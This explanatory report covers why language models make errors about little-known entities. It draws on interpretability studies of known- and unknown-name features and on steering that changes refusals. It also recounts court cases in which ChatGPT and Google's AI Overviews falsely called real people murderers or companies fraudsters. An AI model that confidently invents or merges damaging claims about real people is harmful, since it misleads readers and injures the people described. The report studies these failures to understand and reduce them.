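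Facts do not have to be new to cause this problem. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that fine-tuning on little-known facts also reduced accuracy. In one experiment, they made two sets of training questions with the same answers ("USA", "soccer" and "actor"). One set was about popular entities, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. Llama-7B scored 44.5% on test questions with different answers after training on the popular set, and 37.4% after training on the obscure set.

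Their explanation involves attention, the part of a language model that controls how much each token influences the processing of others. If a model only weakly associates Wallock with acting, it can learn to produce "actor" more easily from the word "occupation" than from his name. Training then strengthens that shortcut, and the model gives names less weight in later questions. It may answer "actor" for a little-known engineer even if it has stored the right occupation. Results from the two training sets differed little for the most popular test entities and more once less popular ones were included, so training on obscure entities made the model worse at recalling facts about obscure entities.

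Later experiments have confirmed the main results. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented people to control which facts a model had seen. When all the training facts of one type, such as what people studied at university, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Its attention to people's names also fell, consistent with Ghosal and colleagues' explanation. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of this attention and reduced the errors.

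Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the 2024 experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Learning new facts reduced accuracy on known ones by about 15 percentage points. The drop was only about 2 points when they penalised the model for moving too far from the answers it gave earlier in training, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts.

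Another experiment tested whether new facts push out old ones because the model runs out of room. The model could learn a million facts about random codes with almost no effect on what it already knew. But when the new facts were about invented names that resembled real ones, the damage grew quickly with the number of facts. For example, after learning that a made-up city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model could make mistakes about Milan. This suggests that the damage comes from interference between similar names rather than a lack of storage.

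All of these experiments used fairly small models and mostly short questions, so they do not show how much current developers' training affects recall in the leading models. Calderon and colleagues tested models only after their developers had finished training them. Comparing the same model before and after instruction tuning would show how many of its recall failures the tuning caused.

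## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can look for signs in a model's internal activity that it processed a name as unfamiliar before answering, which wrong answers alone do not show. In several models, they have found activity that differs between known and unknown names, and changing this activity affects whether the model declines to answer.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many unrelated concepts.

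A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few features:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the model's list of numbers and b is a constant list. Each feature has a fixed direction d, also a list of numbers, and an activation a, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately while limiting how many features are active at once. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders with 131,072 features per layer of Gemma 2 9B, about 30 of which are active at a time. To interpret a feature, researchers read the passages in which it is most active.

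Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the list while the model is running:

new x = x + αd

A feature might be active whenever a name is obscure, but this correlation doesn't show that it affects the model's answer. It might only respond to unusual spelling. If strengthening the feature makes the model decline a question about a famous person, and strengthening random features by the same amount does not, then the feature can affect the answer. Removing the feature tests whether the model normally relies on it.

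### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

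Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best of these features worked for all four entity types and appeared in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name feature was active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-name feature was active on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player), "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

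As a check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each feature was active.

| Model | Unknown-name feature | Known-name feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown-name feature in the Gemma models was inactive on almost half of the songs. Some titles may have been familiar from older songs or other text.

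Across the three models, the correlation between these features' activation and the token's probability was never above 0.07. The features therefore measure something different from perplexity, which depends entirely on token probabilities.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the instruction-tuned models on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for all four types of entity and also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's parameters greatly reduced refusals, which is good evidence that the model normally relies on the feature. The effects were smaller in the two larger models.

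Evidence that strengthening the known-name feature makes models answer questions they would otherwise refuse is weaker. Gemma 2 2B declined a question about Wilson Brown but invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the feature. On average, the change reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama.

The steering was also very strong, about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point. In one example, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. It declined to answer under moderate steering towards "unknown", but under much stronger steering it began generating text about a soccer player called "Leo Barnhart".

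The features also affect how facts reach the answer. Attention heads are parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Early heads combine the pieces of a name in its last token, and later heads carry facts about the entity from there to where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of these later heads in Gemma 2 2B promoted words such as "Raptors", "Clippers" and "NBA".

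These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name, while strengthening the known-name feature increased it. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's average effect on attention with those of ten random features. The known-name feature had a significantly larger effect than all ten in both Gemma models and than seven in Llama. The unknown-name feature had a significantly larger effect than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but than only one in Gemma 2 9B. A model that answers a question about an unfamiliar name anyway may therefore be using even less of what it has stored about the entity.

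### Declining as the default

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and lead to a particular output. To make the graphs, they replace part of the model with a more interpretable substitute called a cross-layer transcoder.

Anthropic's researchers applied this method in 2025 to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer models have since replaced. They asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name unfamiliar to the model, and it replied that it could find no definite record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and these seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something.

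When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". Strengthening these known-name and known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport instead of declining.

The same model named pickleball as Batkin's sport when it was continuing a sentence outside the chat format. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that pretraining encourages guessing, and suggests that later training made declining to answer the default.

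Some results did not fit this account. Strengthening the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the graphs probably capture only part of the process.

### Partly familiar names

If a familiar name suppresses a model's default refusal, the model may answer even when it lacks the particular fact, whereas a name absent from its training data would leave the refusal in place. A partly familiar name could therefore be more likely to lead to a wrong answer than a completely unfamiliar one.

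The most direct evidence comes from single examples. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the model's features for known names and known answers were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing these features enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. But Karpathy is not obscure, so his example shows how the model handles a missing fact more than how it handles a rare name.

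An informal follow-up, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, also shows that a model can recognise a name but get the fact wrong. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering still affected that answer.

Ferrando and colleagues left out entities that the models knew only a little about, so their results cannot settle the question. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes questions about things that do not exist, provides some behavioural evidence. Models seemed to accept invented entities most often when the place involved was neither rare nor very common. The suggested explanation is that a model can tell when it knows little about a rare place, and knows enough about a common one to spot an invention. This is a plausible interpretation of the models' answers, but it does not rest on measurements of their features.

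Wang and Song tested three newer models in *When the Text Is Silent* (October 2026), using the names of 995 famous people and made-up variants of those names. They asked each model whether it recognised each name as belonging to a specific person, and told it not to guess. The table shows how often the models said yes.

| Model | Famous name | Same first name | Same surname | Unrelated name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
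| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 19% | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% | 14% | 9% | 15% |

The models were no more likely to recognise a name if it shared a first name or surname with a celebrity, so this simple kind of partial familiarity does not seem to mislead them. The recognition rates of 5% to 20% for unrelated names may include some correct answers, because Wang and Song excluded only the names of well-documented people, and some of the remaining names probably belong to real people who are less well known.

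When a name was one letter away from a celebrity's, the models linked it to the celebrity in 66% to 95% of cases. This was usually a sensible reaction to an apparent typo, since the response form had a field for noting the resemblance. In another task, GPT-5.6 Luna had to label a person's occupation from a text that did not mention it. It gave the celebrity's real occupation 17% of the time when the text used the celebrity's exact name, but only about 1% of the time when the name was nearly identical. The models could still mistake someone whose real name is one letter away from a celebrity's for that celebrity.

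Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by asking a model the same questions about real people who appear different numbers of times in its training text, and measuring both the known-name features and the errors. If the hypothesis is right, errors should be most common for people whose names activate the features strongly enough to suppress a refusal, but about whom the model has not learned the answers.

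### Models that answer by default

The hypothesis also depends on the model declining by default, which not all models do. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after its training data ended. The model answered 30% correctly, answered 51% incorrectly, and declined 19%.

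All 147 refusals were about later events, and nearly all began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". The model answered all 153 obscure questions and got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, it named the wrong Best Actor winner for the 1968 Oscars (it was Rod Steiger). Recent dates, rather than obscurity, seem to have triggered the refusals.

Kazei found a feature that was active on every refusal and on 49% of wrong answers. Strengthening it on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly made a refusal phrase the most likely opening every time. But only about a third of the full replies were refusals, because the model often began with "As of" and then gave an answer. Inserting the opening words had much the same effect, so the feature mainly controls how a reply begins.

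Steering away from refusal, along a direction obtained by a different method, turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of the originally correct answers remained correct. Suppressing refusals therefore did not reveal hidden knowledge.

A search of 32,768 features found none that marked confabulation, Kazei's term for a confident wrong answer. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing. Kazei concludes that this model tries to answer by default and makes something up when the fact is missing. The search could have missed a marker, because it covered one autoencoder at one layer, and the autoencoder reconstructed only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

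Llama 3.2 3B behaved very differently, declining 97.5% of the questions about later events that it could not answer correctly. Kazei suspects later training explains this, since Llama 3's developers trained the models to decline questions they had answered confidently but wrongly. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split among models asked for biographies. Some often declined to describe unknown people, while others always wrote a confident biography. A partly familiar name may be especially risky for a model that declines by default, since the model would usually decline to answer about a completely unfamiliar one. A model that always answers can be wrong about completely unfamiliar names too.

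### Detecting false answers from internal features

Errors may be detectable from several features together, even though no single feature marks confabulation. Chen and colleagues built an error detector for Gemma 2 9B from 100 features in layers 23 to 35, choosing those that appeared to raise the probability of a wrong answer compared with the right one.

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The detector had an AUC of 0.93 on test questions from the same dataset as its training data, compared with 0.84 for HaloScope, the best earlier detector tested. On TriviaQA, which it was not trained on, it scored 0.80 and HaloScope scored 0.79. The detector classified 76% of the TriviaQA answers correctly when half of them were false, so it would still miss many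 errors and wrongly flag many true answers.

Chen and colleagues describe the features as causing hallucinations, but they only estimated each feature's contribution to the output and left steering for future work. Some of the features matched narrow types of error, such as wrongly giving the year as 1993 or confusing Tesla with Edison. In an older Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a more general feature that was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". Used alone, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.73.

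A detector can also do well by recognising difficult questions, without measuring anything about the model's knowledge. Kazei controlled for this by comparing predictions of whether an answer was correct based on internal activity with those based on the question alone. On PopQA, internal activity improved predictions by about 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but only about 4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Internal activity can therefore help predict errors in some models, but a detector that works on one may not work on another. Neither study shows whether detection is equally reliable for rare and well-known entities.

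### Interference between stored facts

In their survey, Badhe and colleagues suggest several other reasons why models have trouble with rare facts. One is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so changing one feature can affect others. The survey describes theoretical work suggesting that rare features overlap more and are therefore subject to more interference.

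Kaplan and colleagues provide causal evidence of interference during fine-tuning. They created realistic names, random codes, and names that fell between the two in how closely they resembled real ones, then taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind. The similarity figures compare the model's representations of the invented names and of real cities before fine-tuning.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
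|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Mostly code, some real name pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Mostly real name pieces, some code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Only real name pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million facts, the loss reached 39 points for realistic names but at most 4 for codes. The researchers explain this with a simple model of memory. When training links the invented city of Bergadena to Greece, the score for "Greece" as Milan's country changes by approximately

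learning rate × effect on the answer "Greece" × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

The more the two names' representations overlap, the more the update affects Milan. The model forgets a fact when another answer scores higher than the right one. It may forget rare facts more easily because the right answer starts with a smaller lead, but Kaplan and colleagues tracked only facts that the model already knew well. In this account, it is still conjecture that interference during pretraining harms rare facts more than common ones.

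In Hu and colleagues' test with pairs of similar scientists, models made fewer errors when at least one of the two was in the top 1% by fame. This suggests that interference is not simply a matter of famous names overpowering obscure ones.

### Training signal, tokens and sampling

Badhe and colleagues also argue that rare facts produce weak and irregular adjustments during training. Kandpal and colleagues deleted relevant documents and retrained a model. Their experiment is causal evidence that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy, but it does not show why. The model may never have learned the fact, later training may have overwritten it, or the model may have stored it but failed to recall it. Testing a model just after it is trained on a rare fact, and again later in training, would help distinguish these possibilities.

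Another possible reason models learn less about rare names is that the names are split into many tokens. In Ferrando and colleagues' work, early attention heads have to combine these tokens, and splitting could cause errors at that step. But Kaplan and colleagues' model learned every fact about codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", which probably also split into many tokens. Splitting therefore does not prevent a model from learning a fact it sees repeatedly, though it might make it harder to learn a fact seen only once or twice. A fair test would compare equally rare names with different numbers of tokens.

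The survey's last suggestion concerns how models select tokens. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before choosing one at random, for example by keeping only the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability. Badhe and colleagues argue that this often discards the right token for a rare fact.

Discarding unlikely tokens can remove a correct answer, but the effect at each step is limited. If the right name is a single token with a probability of 4%, discarding it raises the chance of a wrong answer from 96% to 100%. Kazei had the models always choose the most likely token, so discarding unlikely ones cannot explain why Qwen3-1.7B got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong.

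## False descriptions in deployed systems and whether readers notice

Court papers and complaints record false descriptions that reached people outside research tests, and sometimes what those people did next. They provide little evidence of how often such errors happen, and some of the people described are fairly well known. Experiments on readers are more systematic, but they have mostly used exam and trivia questions, not descriptions of obscure subjects.

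### Answers without a web search

In 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

The privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025 and asked it to fine OpenAI. By then, ChatGPT had started to search the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb looked for a similar case that the model could have confused with his and found none, so the error was probably an invention. The correct details may have been partly luck, since his name suggests that he is Norwegian and Trondheim, where he lives, is one of the country's largest cities.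 Even so, those details would make the story more convincing to anyone who knew him.

The error in Walters v. OpenAI occurred in ChatGPT's summary of a legal complaint. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, asked ChatGPT about a complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation had filed (Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The complaint did not mention the radio host Mark Walters. But ChatGPT described it as a complaint against him for fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025).

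According to the court's order, ChatGPT summarised the complaint accurately when Riehl pasted in parts of it. When he gave it only a web link, it first replied that it could not open links, then produced the false summary when he tried again. The conversation therefore included both tasks that researchers test separately, summarising supplied text and answering without it.

In May 2025, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because it found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argues that Riehl checked the summary immediately and found the mistake. It also argues that Walters is a nationally known public figure, which makes him a doubtful example of an obscure subject. The model may have added his name to a gun-rights case because he is a gun-rights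 advocate and his name often appears in similar texts.

### Web answers that merge different subjects

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that appear above the ordinary search results. A language model writes them using pages the search engine has found, and they include links to some of those pages. In three court cases about them, the most likely error is merging, where the answer attaches facts about one person or company to another.

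Wolf River Electric installs solar panels in Minnesota. According to the complaint in its *Summons* (2025), employees looked at the results of a search for "wolf river electric lawsuit" in September 2024 and found an AI overview stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The overview listed misleading claims, high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. The attorney general had sued four other solar companies and some lenders in 2022, but not Wolf River.

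The overview cited four pages: a newspaper article about hidden fees, a customer review, the attorney general's announcement of the real lawsuit and a local news report about it. According to the complaint, none of them reported a lawsuit against Wolf River, and the last two did not mention the company. Another overview stated that the attorney general had sued Wolf River "along with other solar companies". A third overview listed Wolf River among the lenders, although the company does not lend money.

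Wolf River blames the overviews for large losses. Former customers told its staff that they had cancelled after finding the supposed lawsuit through Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. In March 2025, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even though the chief executive had explained that the claims were false. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the case as stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River can point to lost business and does not seem to be a public figure. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline to move it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed the company.

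A German case involves companies with similar names. Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publisher that sells books and magazines under 12 imprints. In January 2026, someone searched for its name with "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and linked it to subscription traps and two other businesses, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH. It also included advice not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, another overview gave "Medienverlag24" as an alternative name for the shop.

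The publishers sued, and a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with these businesses. The first source cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention them. In May 2026, the court issued a preliminary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW.

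The overview may have combined real complaints about the shop with accusations against someone else. In court, Google presented reviews from customers who complained that the shop had taken their money and not delivered their subscriptions. The judges replied that a review does not prove that its claims are true, and that none of the reviews supported the link with the other businesses. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

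Models can merge two people even when their names are not similar. James Keene is an American author and television producer whose work as an FBI operative was the basis for the drama series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his allegation that AI Overviews presented him as a murderer serving a life sentence. One overview cited Wikipedia, but Keene says in his complaint that the article contained no such claim. In June 2026, another overview placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. The life sentence and the prison match those of Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer from whom Keene had tried to get a confession. Keene alleges that false overviews kept appearing until at least late September 2026, long after he told Google about them. A judge has allowed part of the case to proceed, but Keene has not yet proved his claims.

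A merged description can be harder to catch than an invented one, because most of its details may be true of somebody. Anyone who clicked on the sources for the Wolf River overview would have found a real lawsuit against solar companies over hidden fees, so a quick look might well have seemed to confirm the claim. Only a reader who searched those pages for the company's name would have noticed that it was missing.

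The Wolf River case also suggests how obscurity could cause this kind of error even when the system searches the web. A search for a famous company's name and the word "lawsuit" will usually find pages about that company's lawsuits. If a small company has never had one, the closest matches may be about other companies in the same trade, and the model has to recognise that they are irrelevant. This explanation is plausible, but the court papers do not establish it.

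### What lawsuits cannot show

According to PPC Land, Wolf River's lawsuit is one of at least six filed in the United States over two years alleging defamation by AI systems. We can't calculate an error rate from that count, because nobody knows how many descriptions of people and companies these systems produced or how many were false. Even a very reliable system could lead to many lawsuits if it had enough users.

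Errors are also more likely to lead to lawsuits when they harm someone. If a model gives the wrong length for the Pequonnock River, nobody has a reason to sue. Nor do people usually sue over errors that flatter them. DLA Piper (2026) describes a German case in which a clinic's chatbot called its two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine and surgery, which they were not. The doctors ran the company that operated the chatbot, and the error might never have reached a court if a consumer organisation had not sued the company.

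The subject's obscurity may not be the cause either. Walters had a nationally syndicated radio show, and Keene's life was the basis of a television series. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is also well known, and in July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit against Google over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). But the number of well-known plaintiffs is not good evidence that fame makes errors more likely. More strangers ask about famous people, so famous people are more likely to hear about a false description, and they may find it easier to pay for a lawsuit. Someone like Holmen might never find out unless he asked about himself.

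The wording of a search is another possible cause. Both the Wolf River and Verlagshaus24 searches included an accusatory word that Google's search box had suggested. A search for "Wolf River Electric" alone might have produced an accurate description. Researchers could separate these effects by choosing companies that nobody has sued, half of them well known and half obscure. They could then search for each name with and without the word "lawsuit" and count how many overviews claimed that a lawsuit existed.

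Error rates for AI Overviews have been measured, but not separately for rare subjects. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* describes a study that the start-up Oumi ran for *The New York Times* using the SimpleQA questions. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

| Google's AI Overviews | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers without adequate support from the sources | 37% | 56% |
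| All answers that were both correct and supported | 54% | 40% |

Accuracy was higher in February, with a newer model, but readers could confirm a smaller share of the answers by following the links.

JetStream Security also repeats an estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers per hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions, so the real number is probably much lower.

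### What readers do with a false answer

The Georgia and Munich courts expected very different things of readers. In Georgia, the court considered what a journalist who had the original document and knew about ChatGPT's limits could reasonably have believed. In Munich, Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that an overview reads as a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable, so users normally have no reason to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to read every linked page. Both courts judged what readers should do without measuring what they actually do.

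Noticing an error is also only part of the problem. Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey reviewed research on how people deal with hallucinated advice for the journal *Current Opinion in Psychology*. According to Analysis Group (2026), the economic consultancy where O'Laughlin works, they separate three things that earlier studies often confuse:

- skepticism, which means recognising that a response is wrong or may need checking;
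- verification, which means using at least one other source to check it;
- reliance, which means using the response in a decision.

The article reviews existing studies and reports no new experiment, but its distinctions help explain the court cases. Riehl checked ChatGPT's summary and did not rely on it. The Wolf River customer cancelled even after the chief executive said the claim was false. The customer may have believed Google over the company, or been unsure and decided that $150,000 was too much to risk. Either way, a warning that the answer might be wrong did not prevent the damage. Checking would also have been difficult, because a small company's customers cannot easily find a page stating that nobody has sued it.

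In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short factual questions, along with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, based on the probabilities the models gave to their answers. When people read the explanations that models normally write, they overestimated how often the answers were right.

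Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. GPT-5's descriptions of little-known rivers in RiDiC were almost as long as those of famous ones. If people judge these descriptions as they judged the explanations, length will give them almost no reason to be less confident about the little-known rivers.

The same researchers also rewrote the explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates then came closer to the model's, and people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so readers do respond to signs of uncertainty when a model gives them. The experiments show that people can misjudge an answer's accuracy, but they used models that are now out of date. They also did not group questions by how well known their subjects were, so they do not show whether people misjudge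 accuracy more when the subject is obscure.

### An average that hides the rare cases

Developers often publish a single accuracy figure for a whole test, and a reader might take it as the chance that any particular statement is correct. In RiDiC, GPT-5's average precision was 0.74 for head rivers and 0.50 for tail rivers. Suppose 90% of people's requests concern head rivers and 10% concern tail rivers. The average precision of the replies is then

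0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.716, or about 0.72

This figure is accurate for the system as a whole and nearly right for the Rio Grande, but it is badly wrong for a tail river such as the Pequonnock. A typical description of a tail river contains about 27 atomic facts. A reader relying on the average would expect about 8 of them to be unsupported, but the actual number is closer to 14.

The average would also hardly change if the model became much worse on rare rivers. The table compares the actual tail precision with a hypothetical value half as high, for different mixtures of requests, with head precision fixed at 0.74.

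| Share of requests about tail rivers | Average if tail precision is 0.50 | Average if tail precision is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.738 | 0.735 |
| 10% | 0.716 | 0.691 |
| 50% | 0.620 | 0.495 |

If 10% of requests are about tail rivers, halving the precision of those replies lowers the average by only 2.5 percentage points. If only 1% are, the change is too small for most tests to detect. Badhe and colleagues argue more generally that common evaluation methods obscure how models perform on rare knowledge, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for rare but serious failures. Publishing separate figures for head and tail entities would solve the averaging problem, although a developer would need to test enough tail entities to get reliable figures.

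The 90% in this example is an assumption. RiDiC measures the quality of descriptions, not how often people ask for them, and requests to a chatbot may be spread differently from Wikipedia page views. People might ask more often about obscure subjects because they cannot easily find the information elsewhere. If so, the average would be lower and would better reflect the quality of descriptions of obscure subjects.

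### Whether trust carries over from famous subjects

People who ask a model about subjects they know well, and find that its answers are mostly right, may also reasonably conclude that it is reliable. Those subjects are likely to include many famous ones, so this experience would be a better guide to the model's accuracy on London than on Doğan Güzel.

The closest evidence on this question comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024). Participants saw whether one question was answered correctly and judged what that implied about another. The researchers collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks from two large benchmarks, and found that people generalise in consistent ways that software can predict.

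Models sometimes fail on questions people expect them to answer correctly. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people would choose to give it. People who see a model do well in one area may use it in another where it is weak. A less capable model makes more obvious mistakes, so people may limit it to questions it can handle.

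These results make it plausible that trust carries over from famous subjects to obscure ones, but do not show it. The questions in the study differed mainly in subject and type of task, such as law or arithmetic. "Describe the Rio Grande" and "Describe the Pequonnock River" are the same kind of task, and someone who doesn't know how models learn might expect both answers to be equally accurate. However, people may also realise that little-known subjects are harder, as they would for a human expert, and be more cautious about a description of a river they have never heard of.

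Experience may also mislead people because they cannot recognise errors about things they do not know. A reader who knows London can notice when a model puts a famous building on the wrong side of the Thames, but would probably not notice a wrong birthplace for Güzel and might even remember that answer as useful. Readers could therefore miss errors about obscure subjects and think the model is more reliable on them than it is. Nobody has measured how much this affects their trust.

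No published experiment appears to have varied how well known the entity is while measuring how confident readers are and how often they check. A direct test would give one group several descriptions of famous rivers, with every statement marked as right or wrong, and give another group nothing. Both groups would then read the same descriptions of obscure rivers, estimate how many statements were correct, and have the chance to look up any they doubted. If trust carries over from famous rivers to obscure ones, the first group should give higher estimates and check fewer statements. A third group could first see marked descriptions of other obscure rivers, which would show whether that experience makes people's estimates more accurate.

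## Tests of retrieval and of checks on the answer

Retrieval means fetching documents or database entries and giving them to a model before it answers. When it works, the model can read an obscure fact instead of recalling it, and large models make few errors when given the facts. Retrieval helps most with rare entities, but models still do worse on them than on well-known ones, largely because the search often misses the right document. Checks that compare several answers from the same model catch guesses that vary but miss errors that the model repeats.

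### From a question to an answer

Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, asked GPT-3.5 where the novelist Ellen Litman studied. From memory, it answered Stanford University. With retrieval, it gave the right answer, the University of Pittsburgh. Retrieval has four steps:

1. Software turns the question into a search query.
2. A search program compares the query with a collection of documents, in this case Wikipedia, and ranks them.
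3. The system adds one or more of the top passages to the prompt. Here it added a short biography of Litman.
4. The model writes an answer using the passages, its memory or both.

For a rare entity, this can go wrong in several ways:

- the collection has no document about the entity, as English Wikipedia has none about most of the rivers in Wikidata;
- the document exists, but the search misses it;
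- the search finds a document about something else with the same or a similar name;
- the model receives the right document but misreads or ignores it.

In *Think Before You Link*, Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) measured how often errors came from the search and how often they came from the model. They took news-style passages with pictures in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese, marked a name or phrase in each, and had a model find the title of the matching English Wikipedia page. Their best system used a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, which could search up to 20 times and reason between searches. In 72% of its 841 errors, no search had returned the right page. In another 23.5%, the model considered the right entity but rejected it. Every entity had an English Wikipedia page, so the test leaves out cases where no document exists.

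One error involved similar names. An Indonesian passage referred to Kinabalu, a parliamentary constituency in Malaysia. The search ranked the page for the city of Kota Kinabalu first and the constituency's page ninth, and the model chose the city.

Misreading is most common in small models. Maekawa and colleagues gave Flan-T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, a passage describing Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary White and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. When they asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, the model answered Mary White. Larger models do better but still make mistakes with documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports hallucinations in 10 of 25 answers that ChatGPT and Gemini gave from supplied documents, and in 2 of 15 from Google's NotebookLM. The test was small, did not focus on rare entities and counted some problems that were not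 factual errors.

### Why a search misses rare names

Keyword search, usually done with BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to uncommon words. A rare name is therefore a good search term if the document spells it the same way. Learned search uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into embeddings, then finds the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. It can match "doctor" with "physician", but it may not distinguish well between two unfamiliar names.

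Sciavolino and colleagues found in 2021 that learned search did much worse than keyword search on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions based on Wikidata, particularly when the questions were about uncommon entities. *RPDR* (2026) suggests this happens because many rare names differ from others only in small parts, and a search model trained on few examples of the full name may mainly match a common word in it, such as "John".

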